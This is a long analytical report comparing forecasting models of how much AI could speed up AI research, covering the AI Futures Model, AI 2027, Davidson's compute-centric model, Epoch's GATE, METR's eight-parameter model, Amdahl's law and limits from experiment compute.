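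| Automated coder (coding uplift of 20x to 32x) | 4.5x to 5.7x | 1x to 1.1x | 1.6x to 1.9x |
| AI matches the median researcher's taste | 10x | 1.1x | 2.3x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 10x to 100x (assumed) | 3.4x | 7x to 12x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 10x to 100x (assumed) | 46x | 90x to 160x, before limits on taste |

A 1.5x speedup comes shortly before the automated coder milestone. A coding uplift of about 12x could produce it without any other improvement. By then AI would be doing most of the coding, but people would still choose the experiments.

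A 3x speedup falls between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. Coding alone would need an uplift of about 2,600x to produce it, so much of the gain would have to come from research taste. If serial coding labour were 10 to 15 times today's, AI would need better taste than roughly 80% of researchers. A 3x speedup signifies a much more capable system in this model than in AI 2027, where it came before the superhuman coder, from AI with the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile.

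A 10x speedup would mean that AI had fully automated AI research or was close to doing so. Faster coding alone could not plausibly produce this speedup, since even unlimited coding labour would give only about 15x. AI 2027 estimated a 25x speedup from its superhuman AI researcher, but that system also worked faster than human researchers and ran as many copies.

These placements depend heavily on the 15x ceiling, for which the model's 90% interval runs from 2x to 201x. With a ceiling of 2x and other settings unchanged, coding would contribute about 1.2x at the automated coder milestone, and the company could reach 10x only with research taste beyond the best human's. With a ceiling of 201x, coding would contribute about 2.5x, and the company could reach 10x shortly before full automation. Growth in compute has a smaller effect. With ten times the experiment compute and the same human staff,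 coding would contribute 1.9x at the automated coder milestone instead of 1.7x.

The wait between milestones is similarly uncertain. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update quoted the model's forecast page for Kokotajlo. When coding uplift sets the date of the automated coder, the median dates are October 2027 for the automated coder and November 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. The 80% interval for the researcher is April 2027 to September 2036. The reader also found dates of November 2027 and June 2028 on the page that explains the model. Full automation would therefore come 7 to 13 months after the automated coder. The remaining wait would be somewhat longer than that at a 1.5x speedup, shorter at 3x and close to zero at 10x.

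### Smaller speedups before the automated coder

The AI 2027 timelines forecast estimated much larger speedups than the AI Futures Model does for AI systems that could not yet automate all coding. With median settings, its method based on time horizons predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, or in September 2028 if each doubling of the horizon took as long as the one before. Under Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts the same milestone in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year delay as follows.

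| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other settings, mainly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the two-year change is that the new model corrects the old forecast's mistake about diminishing returns. The post's calculation for Lifland's median case uses a β of about 0.315, so a tenfold gain in software efficiency roughly halves the pace of further gains from the same research effort. With constant staff and compute, a company with a steady multiplier of 2 would be back to its original pace once its software was ten times as efficient.

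The old forecast also gave partly capable systems higher multipliers than the new model does. About half of the difference came from the coding error that Lifland and Jurkovic had found earlier, and the rest from an optimistic choice of rule.

Two of the five years of delay therefore come directly from smaller or less lasting speedups. Another comes from experiment compute, and the remaining two have little to do with how well AI does research. The December post says modelling changes moved its authors' views more than new evidence did, so most of the delay did not come from observations of actual AI systems.

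### After full automation

Once AI does all the research, further coding gains matter less and less because the compute available for experiments limits their effect. The model's fastest takeoffs therefore depend mainly on research taste. Better software produces AI with better taste. That AI gets more from each experiment and so improves the software further. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

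Suppose compute and coding labour stay fixed and research taste grows as S^m, where S is software efficiency. The growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to S^(m − β), which rises over time if m is greater than β. The AI Futures Model calls this self-sustaining acceleration a taste-only singularity, though limits on research taste would eventually end it.

Each doubling of the progress multiplier takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the previous one. The December post's median case uses β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes ideas 2.1 times as hard to find but improves taste only 1.8 times. Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last, and taste alone cannot sustain the acceleration. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one.

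The median simulation takes five years to go from the automated coder to superintelligence, but the spread is wide. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations under Lifland's settings, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as AI 2027. Many simulations in which doublings don't get faster also reach superintelligence quickly, because more compute can get a company there even without a taste-only singularity.

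Both lead authors expect it to take less time than that. Lifland told AXRP that his median was two years, with about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. Kokotajlo's median was about a year and a half. In December, Lifland raised the model's probability of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%, and in under one year from 26% to 30%. He argued that the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and that a company with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo calls it the best model available but trusts it less for takeoff than for the arrival of the automated coder.

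The length of takeoff is especially sensitive to how quickly AI gains research taste. The AI Futures Model bases its estimate of this speed on how fast AI passed through the human range in other fields, which may not resemble AI research. In August 2026 Lifland raised his setting for this speed from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo uses 3 and about 4, and Halstead uses 2.69 and 4.35. The changes followed a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, its preliminary results put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans on tasks whose outcomes can be checked.

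These differences are enough to change whether the model's central case accelerates. If β stays at 0.315 and *m* changes in proportion to both settings, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last under Lifland's new values, about 11% less time under Kokotajlo's values, and about 8% less under Halstead's values. Whether a company at 10x is in a self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on a quantity that researchers have barely begun to measure, and for which these estimates differ only modestly. The calculation does not apply at 1.5x or 3x, because it assumes that AI already does all the research.

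Several other settings can lengthen the median takeoff beyond six and a half years. They include the growth of software efficiency in 2024, the ratio of top to median research taste, how much progress slows with less experiment compute, the maximum gain from coding, and the research taste of the first automated coder. Another is how far AI must advance past the best human researcher before it matches the top experts in other fields.

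### The 2026 updates

The predicted date of the automated coder depends most on how METR's time horizon grows and what horizon an automated coder needs. With Kokotajlo's median settings from December, the model predicts this milestone in 2029. If every doubling of the horizon took equally long, instead of getting faster, the date would move to 2034, or to 2030 with a shorter doubling time of about four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) builds on the same model but aims to be easier to understand and more robust.

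In April, both forecasters moved their median dates for the automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR had published a new version of its measurements, and recent AI models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

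In August the model's developers added two other ways of dating the automated coder, based on coding uplift and on the revenue of the leading AI company. They give the most weight to coding uplift because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an automated coder, although time horizons are easier to measure. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They concede that they may have favoured values that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift method before he chose his settings.

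The August version also accounts for the time needed to retrain AI models before they benefit from new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts now cover what would happen if development went as fast as technology allows, so a government-imposed slowdown would not make them wrong. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, considered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too high and gave 60% instead. As of early October 2026, the August update was the latest one on timelines on the AI Futures Project's blog.

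#### Extrapolating coding uplift

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning coding uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x and a doubling time of five months for the gain. If *t* is the number of months since the uplift was *u*₀, then

*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/5).

Going from 1.5x to 3x raises the gain from 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings, or 10 months. Going from 3x to 10x raises it from 2 to 9, which is 2.17 doublings, or about 11 months. Going from 10x to 20x, Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder, would take another five and a half months. Starting from 2x in August 2026, coding uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 10x in December 2027 and 20x in May 2028. Under his settings, the full model reaches the automated coder somewhat earlier, partly because the doubling time shortens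 as AI takes over more tasks.

All these figures are for coding uplift, which is a form of labour uplift and much larger than the progress multiplier. The uplift seems to be parallel, although the AI Futures Project describes it as a speedup for software engineers, which sounds serial. The model derives it from the total amount of coding labour, and the April update calls the model's current estimate parallel coding uplift. The December settings also fit a parallel reading. In Kokotajlo's median case, the automated coder arrived in 2029 but serial coding labour did not reach 10x until May 2030, so a serial uplift of 32x for the automated coder would have been inconsistent with those settings.

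If the gain is parallel, coding uplifts of 1.5x, 3x and 10x give progress multipliers of only about 1.07, 1.2 and 1.45, with research taste and experiment compute unchanged. If it is serial, the multipliers are about 1.15, 1.4 and 2, and an automated coder would give a multiplier of roughly 2.4 to 3. A 3x multiplier would then come around the time of the automated coder instead of well after it. Either way, a company that reports a tenfold coding speedup could be far from a tenfold research speedup.

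The five-month doubling time is a judgement. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The adjusted estimate is about three and a half months, because the model in the later survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose a longer time partly out of deference to other researchers. The trend between the two surveys is also uncertain because they used different groups of staff and different kinds of average.

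The starting value matters just as much. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true value today were 1.2x instead of 2x, every future date in the extrapolation would come almost a year later.

A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that no speedup of human coders, however large, shows that AI can code without them. The reply on the blog was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so a rising speedup indicates how close AI is to doing all the work. The reader responded that the best coders might pass a 32x speedup before any manager could do without them, or managers might start giving their requests directly to AI well before 32x.

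## Models based on the share of research automated

The AI Futures Model tracks the share of coding tasks that AI can do and treats research taste as a separate quantity. Other models use a single variable, the share of all tasks that AI can do, which they estimate from effective compute. Some of them convert this share into a speedup. A 3x speedup could mean that AI does less than a third of research tasks or more than 99% of them, depending on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for slow work on others.

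### From share to speedup

The most cautious conversion is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share *f* of researchers' time, and does them *a* times as fast. Work that used to take a year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*a* years, so

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*a*).

If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly, the tasks left to people would limit the speedup to 1/(1 − *f*). AI would have to do 33% of the work for a speedup of 1.5x, 67% for 3x and 90% for 10x.

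Amdahl's law assumes that one task can't substitute for another. In practice, a team with plentiful coding help might build and test four designs instead of spending a week deciding which one to build. The Cobb-Douglas function, which Kwa used to combine code with other work, allows such substitution. If AI does a share *f* of tasks and makes them 30 times as productive, while people put the same effort as before into each of the others, research output is multiplied by 30^*f*. A speedup of 1.5x then requires AI to do about 12% of tasks, 3x about 32% and 10x about 68%.

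Economists have a more general formula that contains both cases, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

output = [*f* A^ρ + (1 − *f*) H^ρ]^(1/ρ).

A is the effort put into each automated task, and H is the effort put into each task left to people, both relative to before AI. ρ determines how easily one task can substitute for another. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output depends only on the tasks that receive the least effort, as in Amdahl's law.

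People whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones, which raises H to 1/(1 − *f*). If AI labour is also unlimited and ρ is negative, the AI term disappears and

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f*)^(1 + 1/|ρ|).

The AI Futures Model uses ρ = −2 for coding, so its exponent is 1.5. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a best guess of ρ = −0.5, which gives an exponent of 3.

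| How tasks combine | Share needed for 1.5x | Share needed for 3x | Share needed for 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, unlimited AI labour | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| CES with ρ = −2 (AI Futures Model, for coding), unlimited AI labour | 24% | 52% | 78% |
| CES with ρ = −0.5 (Davidson), unlimited AI labour | 13% | 31% | 54% |
| Cobb-Douglas, AI 30 times as productive | 12% | 32% | 68% |

The Cobb-Douglas row has a higher share for 10x than the row above it only because it limits AI to 30 times the human level and keeps people at their old tasks. A Cobb-Douglas function is a poor guide to large speedups because, with unlimited AI labour, it would give an unlimited speedup from any share, however small.

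The speedups in the table are multipliers on research labour. Progress speeds up by less because of crowding and scarce compute, which Forethought accounts for by raising the labour multiplier to the power of 0.3. With that adjustment, speeding up progress by 1.5x, 3x and 10x requires AI to do 74%, 97% and 99.95% of the work under Amdahl's law, or 36%, 70% and 92% with ρ = −0.5.

Those last three figures are close to the 33%, 67% and 90% in the first row of the table because easy substitution cubes the effect of automation, and an exponent of 0.3 almost undoes the cubing. Applying Amdahl's law directly to software progress therefore gives nearly the same answer as using Davidson's ρ and then allowing for crowding and scarce compute.

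### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's model, built at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. AI counts as able to automate a task if switching to it would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

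Davidson first estimates how much harder the second milestone is than the first. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 arithmetic operations and training AI that can do all of them would take 10^36, a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute. The evidence for this gap is weak and indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. The relation between brain size and intelligence suggests a factor of only about 100. Davidson considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

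Davidson next estimates how fast the largest training run would grow through human investment alone. Its effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. Software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. A simple calculation with these rates gives about eight years to cross the gap. The full simulation gives about 12 because it includes more obstacles.

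The simulation then adds the effects of AI automation. As AI takes over tasks in software and chip research, both advance faster. Automation in the rest of the economy raises output, which provides more money for larger training runs. With these effects included, the time falls from 12 years to about five.

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different settings. The median time to cross the gap was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5. This median is below five years partly because the simulations include cases where AI research is easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already have automated 40% of research. Counting only tasks in software and chip research, the median time from 20% to 100% is 4.3 years, with an 80% interval from 1.6 to 14.6. This takes longer because AI reaches 20% of research tasks before it reaches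 20% of the economy. If full automation needed only about 10^31 operations, the medians would be 1.7 years for the economy and 3.7 for research.

#### The speedup at each level of automation

Davidson gives a range for the effect of automating any share *f* of tasks. At the low end, AI matches people's output on the tasks it takes over, and the benefit comes from people moving to the remaining tasks. At the high end, AI labour is unlimited and the effect is 1/(1 − *f*)³. The figures for 90% in the table below use the same formulas, and the last column converts research work to software progress using Forethought's exponent of 0.3.

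| Share of research tasks automated | Research work done per year | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x to 2x | 1.07x to 1.2x |
| 50% | 2x to 8x | 1.2x to 1.9x |
| 75% | 4x to 64x | 1.5x to 3.5x |
| 90% | 10x to 1,000x | 2x to 8x |

Davidson applies the figures for research work directly to annual progress, as a short-term effect. But the full model includes a penalty for parallel work and a limit set by experiment compute, so the last column is probably the better guide to the progress multiplier. By that column, AI that did half of all research tasks might or might not give a 1.5x speedup, and a 3x speedup would require AI to do at least 70% of them.

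The formulas can't be used at 100% automation, where people have no work left to do. Davidson expects full automation to increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold, and the next doubling of software efficiency to take a month or less. By the measurements Davidson cites, human researchers alone double efficiency roughly once a year, so progress would be at least 12 times as fast.

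In the simulations, the median doubling time of software efficiency is 2.4 years five years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. It falls to 1.2 years two years before full automation, and to 0.2 years one year before. Human investment alone would give a doubling time of about 2.2 years, so software progress is about 1.8 times as fast as it would be with human investment alone two years before full automation, and 11 times as fast one year before. Interpolation puts a 1.5x speedup about three years before full automation, 3x a little under two years before and 10x one year before.

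These placements are rough because the doubling times also reflect differences in how fast human investment grows, and because rounding alone means the 11x could be anywhere from 9x to 15x. Full automation here means automating the whole economy, and research would probably be fully automated sooner. Even so, the waits are much longer than in the AI 2027 scenario.

In Davidson's simulations, progress accelerates well before full automation, but this acceleration is not strictly self-sustaining because spending and hardware are also growing. Davidson thinks that once AI could do all the research, software progress would more likely than not keep accelerating on its own.

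#### Objections to the model

A critic who examined the model's code found that it calculates the compute needed for 5% or 10% automation by extending the gap between 20% and 100% downwards. If new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected, while the requirement for 20% automation stays the same, the model lowers the requirement for 5% automation to about a twelfth of its previous value. Investors then wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. Evidence about the hardest tasks doesn't justify either change. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the early requirements fixed, takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

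This matters more for 1.5x than for the other two speedups. With ρ = −0.5 and unlimited AI labour, a 1.5x increase in research work needs only 13% automation, which is within the range the questionable rule covers. The model's estimate of how long before full automation this increase would occur therefore depends partly on a rule that the critic thinks Davidson chose for convenience.

The critic objects more broadly to drawing conclusions about the world by changing one parameter at a time. For example, Davidson concludes that for a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and helps automate the rest. But if the gap is wide because AI is hard to fit into existing work, AI labour may also be a poor substitute for human labour. Full automation came later when the critic widened the gap to ten million, lowered ρ to −1.25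 and removed the option of making up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. Lowering ρ to −1.25 would also reduce the maximum boost to research work from 50% automation, from 8x to 3.5x.

Another problem is that automation may create new tasks. Davidson measures the share against the tasks of 2020, so AI could do 100% of them and still leave work for people. Davidson suggests including any new tasks in the training requirement and lowering ρ. The critic replies that the requirement would then change over time, and users would have to forecast much of what the model is supposed to predict.

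These objections weaken Davidson's dates and durations more than the formulas that link the share of research automated to the speedup. The formulas require only a value for ρ and an agreed list of tasks, although neither is easy to obtain.

### GATE and investment-driven research

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, uses Davidson's idea of a gap, with a simpler rule for how automation increases across it. Below a threshold of effective compute, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level. Above it, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task.

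Suppose that the share of research automated starts close to zero and that full automation takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Each tenfold increase then adds 25 percentage points to the share. If Amdahl's law gave the speedup, a company at 1.5x would need about 460 times its current effective compute to reach full automation. The multiple would be about 22 at 3x and 2.5 at 10x.

GATE itself does not convert the share into a research speedup, however. Its equation for software is

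growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where S is software efficiency and I is the money invested in software research. The constant θ sets how productive that money is, φ how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and λ how strongly progress responds to investment. There is no term for AI labour. Epoch AI says this keeps the model simple, and that investment becomes a more suitable measure as AI takes over from human researchers.

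AI can therefore speed up software research in GATE only by making the economy richer or research more worth funding. With a fixed research budget, AI that could do 90% of all tasks would not speed up software progress. To make progress *m* times as fast from the same level of software, the economy has to invest *m*^(1/λ) times as much. If λ were one half, speedups of 1.5x, 3x and 10x would take 2.25, 9 and 100 times the investment. These figures measure budgets, so we can infer little from them about what the AI can do.

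GATE also includes an upper limit on software efficiency. When software is halfway to that limit on a logarithmic scale, the same investment produces half the growth it would without the limit. The limit slows progress equally with and without AI, so it doesn't change the progress multiplier. Near the limit, research could run at ten times its pace without AI while the software still improved slowly.

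### METR's eight-parameter model

METR published a model in February 2026 that covers only AI research and uses Amdahl's law throughout. Kwa built it in about 15 hours, and it has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Software efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × [L / (1 − *f*)]^α × C^ζ,

where L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. As in the AI Futures Model, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. Dividing L by 1 − *f* represents people concentrating on the tasks that AI cannot do.

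The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, the curve can be rearranged to give

1/(1 − *f*) = 1 + (CS/E)^v,

where *v* sets how quickly automation follows from better AI. The left-hand side is the labour uplift. The uplift minus one therefore grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, which is the rule that the AI Futures Project uses in its simple extrapolation of coding uplift.

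Kwa estimates that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which implies a labour uplift of 1.33x to 2x. The median forecast is 99% automation in 2032, though the text gives both the middle and the end of that year. A hand calculation using the midpoint of every parameter's range puts 67% automation, a labour uplift of 3x, around mid-2027. It puts 90% automation, an uplift of 10x, in spring 2029 and 99% in early 2033, slightly later than the published median.

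The progress multiplier is much smaller than the labour uplift, because the model raises the uplift to the power α. Kwa's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, with a midpoint of about 0.21. At 99% automation, the labour uplift is 100x, but the progress multiplier is about 2.6 with the midpoint α and about 5 with the highest.

| Progress multiplier | Share needed, midpoint α | Share needed, highest α |
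|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 85% | 69% |
| 3x | 99.4% | 96% |
| 10x | 99.998% | 99.9% |

At the midpoint, a 3x progress multiplier thus comes after the model's main milestone, and a 10x multiplier leaves people with about 1/50,000 of the original work. The difference between 99.9% and 99.998% automation probably means nothing in practice. Readers can learn little about 10x from a model of this kind, except that 10x would require essentially complete automation.

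In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. This increase is not a progress multiplier, because it includes the effect of growth in compute. At the midpoints, the assumed growth in compute alone raises research output about 100-fold over the period, and further automation raises it only about threefold.

The model never reaches full automation, because its curve only approaches 100%. A given speedup also leaves much further to go than in GATE. Going from 90% to 99% requires effective compute to grow between 37-fold and 24,000-fold, depending on *v*, compared with 2.3-fold under GATE's rule with a 10,000-fold gap. Neither curve comes from data on AI research. Kwa chose the S-shape because each improvement in AI should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work, which is plausible if the last tasks are the hardest. GATE's straight line is plausible if AI that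 can do 90% of a researcher's job is nearly able to do the rest.

Progress in METR's model never sustains its own acceleration. With human staff and compute held fixed, a 1% gain in software efficiency changes the growth rate by about (αv*f* − β)%. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the growth rate always falls.

Kwa intended the model to be conservative, but one assumption makes progress faster, which is that labour and compute combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function. A shortage of one therefore holds back the other less than in the AI Futures Model. The largest omission is research taste beyond the planning involved in coding. Kwa says takeoff could be faster than predicted if superhuman taste made research far more efficient. The forecast of 99% automation is fairly robust to the other settings. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date moves only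 to 2034.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Amdahl's law is also central to a dispute over AI 2027. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argues that speedups of hundreds or thousands of times are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of AI development. That includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing large training runs and judging outputs in fields such as law and business. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. Newman says that in practice, Amdahl's law often starts to limit further gains at speedups as small as 2x.

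An example in the discussion under the essay assumes that AI development consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is far better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so AI can speed up AI development by at most 100x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied in their takeoff forecast. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress can still more than double, despite the 2x limit that Amdahl's law seems to impose, because if the AI chooses much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, even though the experiments take as long as ever.

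In the formulas, research taste multiplies the value of all the other work, whereas Amdahl's law only counts the time saved on each task. The AI Futures Model likewise multiplies the rate of experiments by taste. The reply is therefore logically sound, but it holds only for an AI with excellent taste. Newman answers that choosing experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it learns to run them. AI 2027 predicts the same order, so its reply does little to support the speedups it predicts for early systems.

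A superhuman coder, for example, does not choose experiments. If coding takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from such a system to 2x, but AI 2027 estimates 5x. The CES formula gives 5x from half of the work if ρ is about −0.76, which means tasks substitute more easily than in the AI Futures Model but less easily than in Davidson's. The estimate needs even easier substitution than this because the 5x refers to software progress, not just the amount of work done. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect plentiful coding labour to make substitution easier by letting the company use its chips better. Amdahl's law cannot settle whether they are right, because that depends on how research works in practice.

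Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a different answer in the comments. AI 2027 defines its later systems by what they can do, and its superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people at whatever would otherwise hold research back, while working 30 times as fast. In the example with 200 activities, an AI that was only as good as people at the ten hardest would still do them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100x to 3,000x. Greenblatt thinks the real limit is experiment compute.

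Newman accepted this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But if a milestone requires AI to be good at every task that could hold research back, it is harder to reach than its name suggests, and Newman might now expect it to take longer. Greenblatt also expects a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 forecasts. He thinks its multipliers are too high, but that its human-only times between milestones are somewhat too long.

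The concession applies to systems that can do a whole job, so it has little bearing on 1.5x and 3x. In AI 2027, a company reaches both speedups before it has a superhuman coder, while AI is still weak at many tasks. Under Amdahl's law, AI would then have to do at least a third of the work for 1.5x and two thirds for 3x, unless the company finds ways around the slow tasks. At 10x, the scenario's best researchers still double the pace of research. This fits Amdahl's law only if their contribution takes up less than a tenth of the original work.

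How long a company would spend between these levels depends on how unevenly AI improves. Lifland expects fairly even progress, because coding projects that last for months have vague goals and few checkable intermediate results, so an AI that can handle them should also handle most other research work. If so, the share of research that AI can do would rise quickly from moderate to nearly all, and a company would reach 10x soon after 3x. Newman expects AI to lag far behind on some messy tasks, in which case a company could remain at 2x or 3x for years.

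Nobody has measured the share of AI research that is automated. Newman knows of no public list of all the tasks involved in making a better AI model, and considers an earlier attempt by Epoch AI too narrow because it covers only designing, running and analysing experiments. Lifland would exclude data collection from the count, while Newman would include it. Kwa's estimate of 25% to 50% for January 2026 is an educated guess, and the high end implies a speedup 1.5 times as large as the low end does.

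## How experiment compute limits the speedup

Even if AI could do every task in AI research, a company would still have to test its ideas on a limited number of chips. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, and the chips used for one test are unavailable for others. A company with a million AI researchers and today's chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. This is why Greenblatt, in his reply to Newman, named experiment compute as the real limit on the pace of research. How much it limits the pace depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

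### The ceiling on research input

The CES function, which the AI Futures Model applies to coding labour and compute, can also describe this trade-off for all research labour. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements. Unless the company gets more chips, AI can then raise research input (the combined effect of labour and compute) to at most α^(1/ρ) times its level without AI help, where α is the weight of compute.

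With a compute weight of one half, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ) if ρ is negative, and there is no ceiling if ρ is zero or positive. The ceiling exceeds 1.5x only if ρ is above about −1.7, 3x only if ρ is above −0.63, and 10x only above −0.30. The next table shows research input at those three values of ρ as labour grows.

| ρ | 2x labour | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
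|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.7 | 1.28x | 1.49x | 1.50x | 1.50x | 1.5x |
| −0.63 | 1.36x | 2.15x | 2.76x | 2.94x | 3x |
| −0.30 | 1.39x | 2.60x | 4.78x | 6.79x | 10x |

Full automation could realistically increase research labour a thousandfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With a thousandfold increase in labour, research input would reach 10x only if ρ were about −0.2 or higher.

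The weight of compute matters as much as ρ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company gets as much research as it can for its money, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put compute's share at a leading company at roughly two thirds. With that weight, the ceiling exceeds 1.5x only if ρ is above −1.0, 3x only if ρ is above −0.37, and 10x only if ρ is above −0.18. The AI Futures Model's 15x ceiling for coding is based on almost the same weight.

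Software progress may also rise less than research input. If its pace is proportional to research input raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.6 (Forethought's figure for the penalty on parallel work), ceilings of 1.5x, 3x and 10x on research input become ceilings of 1.3x, 1.9x and 4x on software progress. With a compute weight of one half, a 10x speedup in software progress then requires ρ above −0.18. The value of λ is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and get 1.4, which would raise the ceilings. However, those estimates use the number of people publishing papers as the measure of research effort.

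Running AI researchers also takes chips, so a company with fixed hardware has to take some compute away from experiments. If it gave the AI researchers half of its experiment compute, the ceiling on its speedup would fall by half. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share was at most 1% at the start. Giving up final training runs would recover little compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute already went to experiments and only 10% to final runs, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. Moving all of that 10% into experiments would increase experiment compute by a ninth.

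### Two opposite estimates

Economists can estimate how easily one input replaces another from how companies respond to prices. If companies shift heavily towards chips when chips become cheaper relative to staff, the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

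Whitfill and Wu first measured research compute as raw computing power and estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean no ceiling on the speedup. They then measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning training runs close to the size of the company's largest, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

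Both results come from the same trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio is wrong by a constant factor, their estimate of σ does not change, but it does if the true ratio shifted over time. The Epoch AI estimate for the same year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, although the two sources may define the categories differently.

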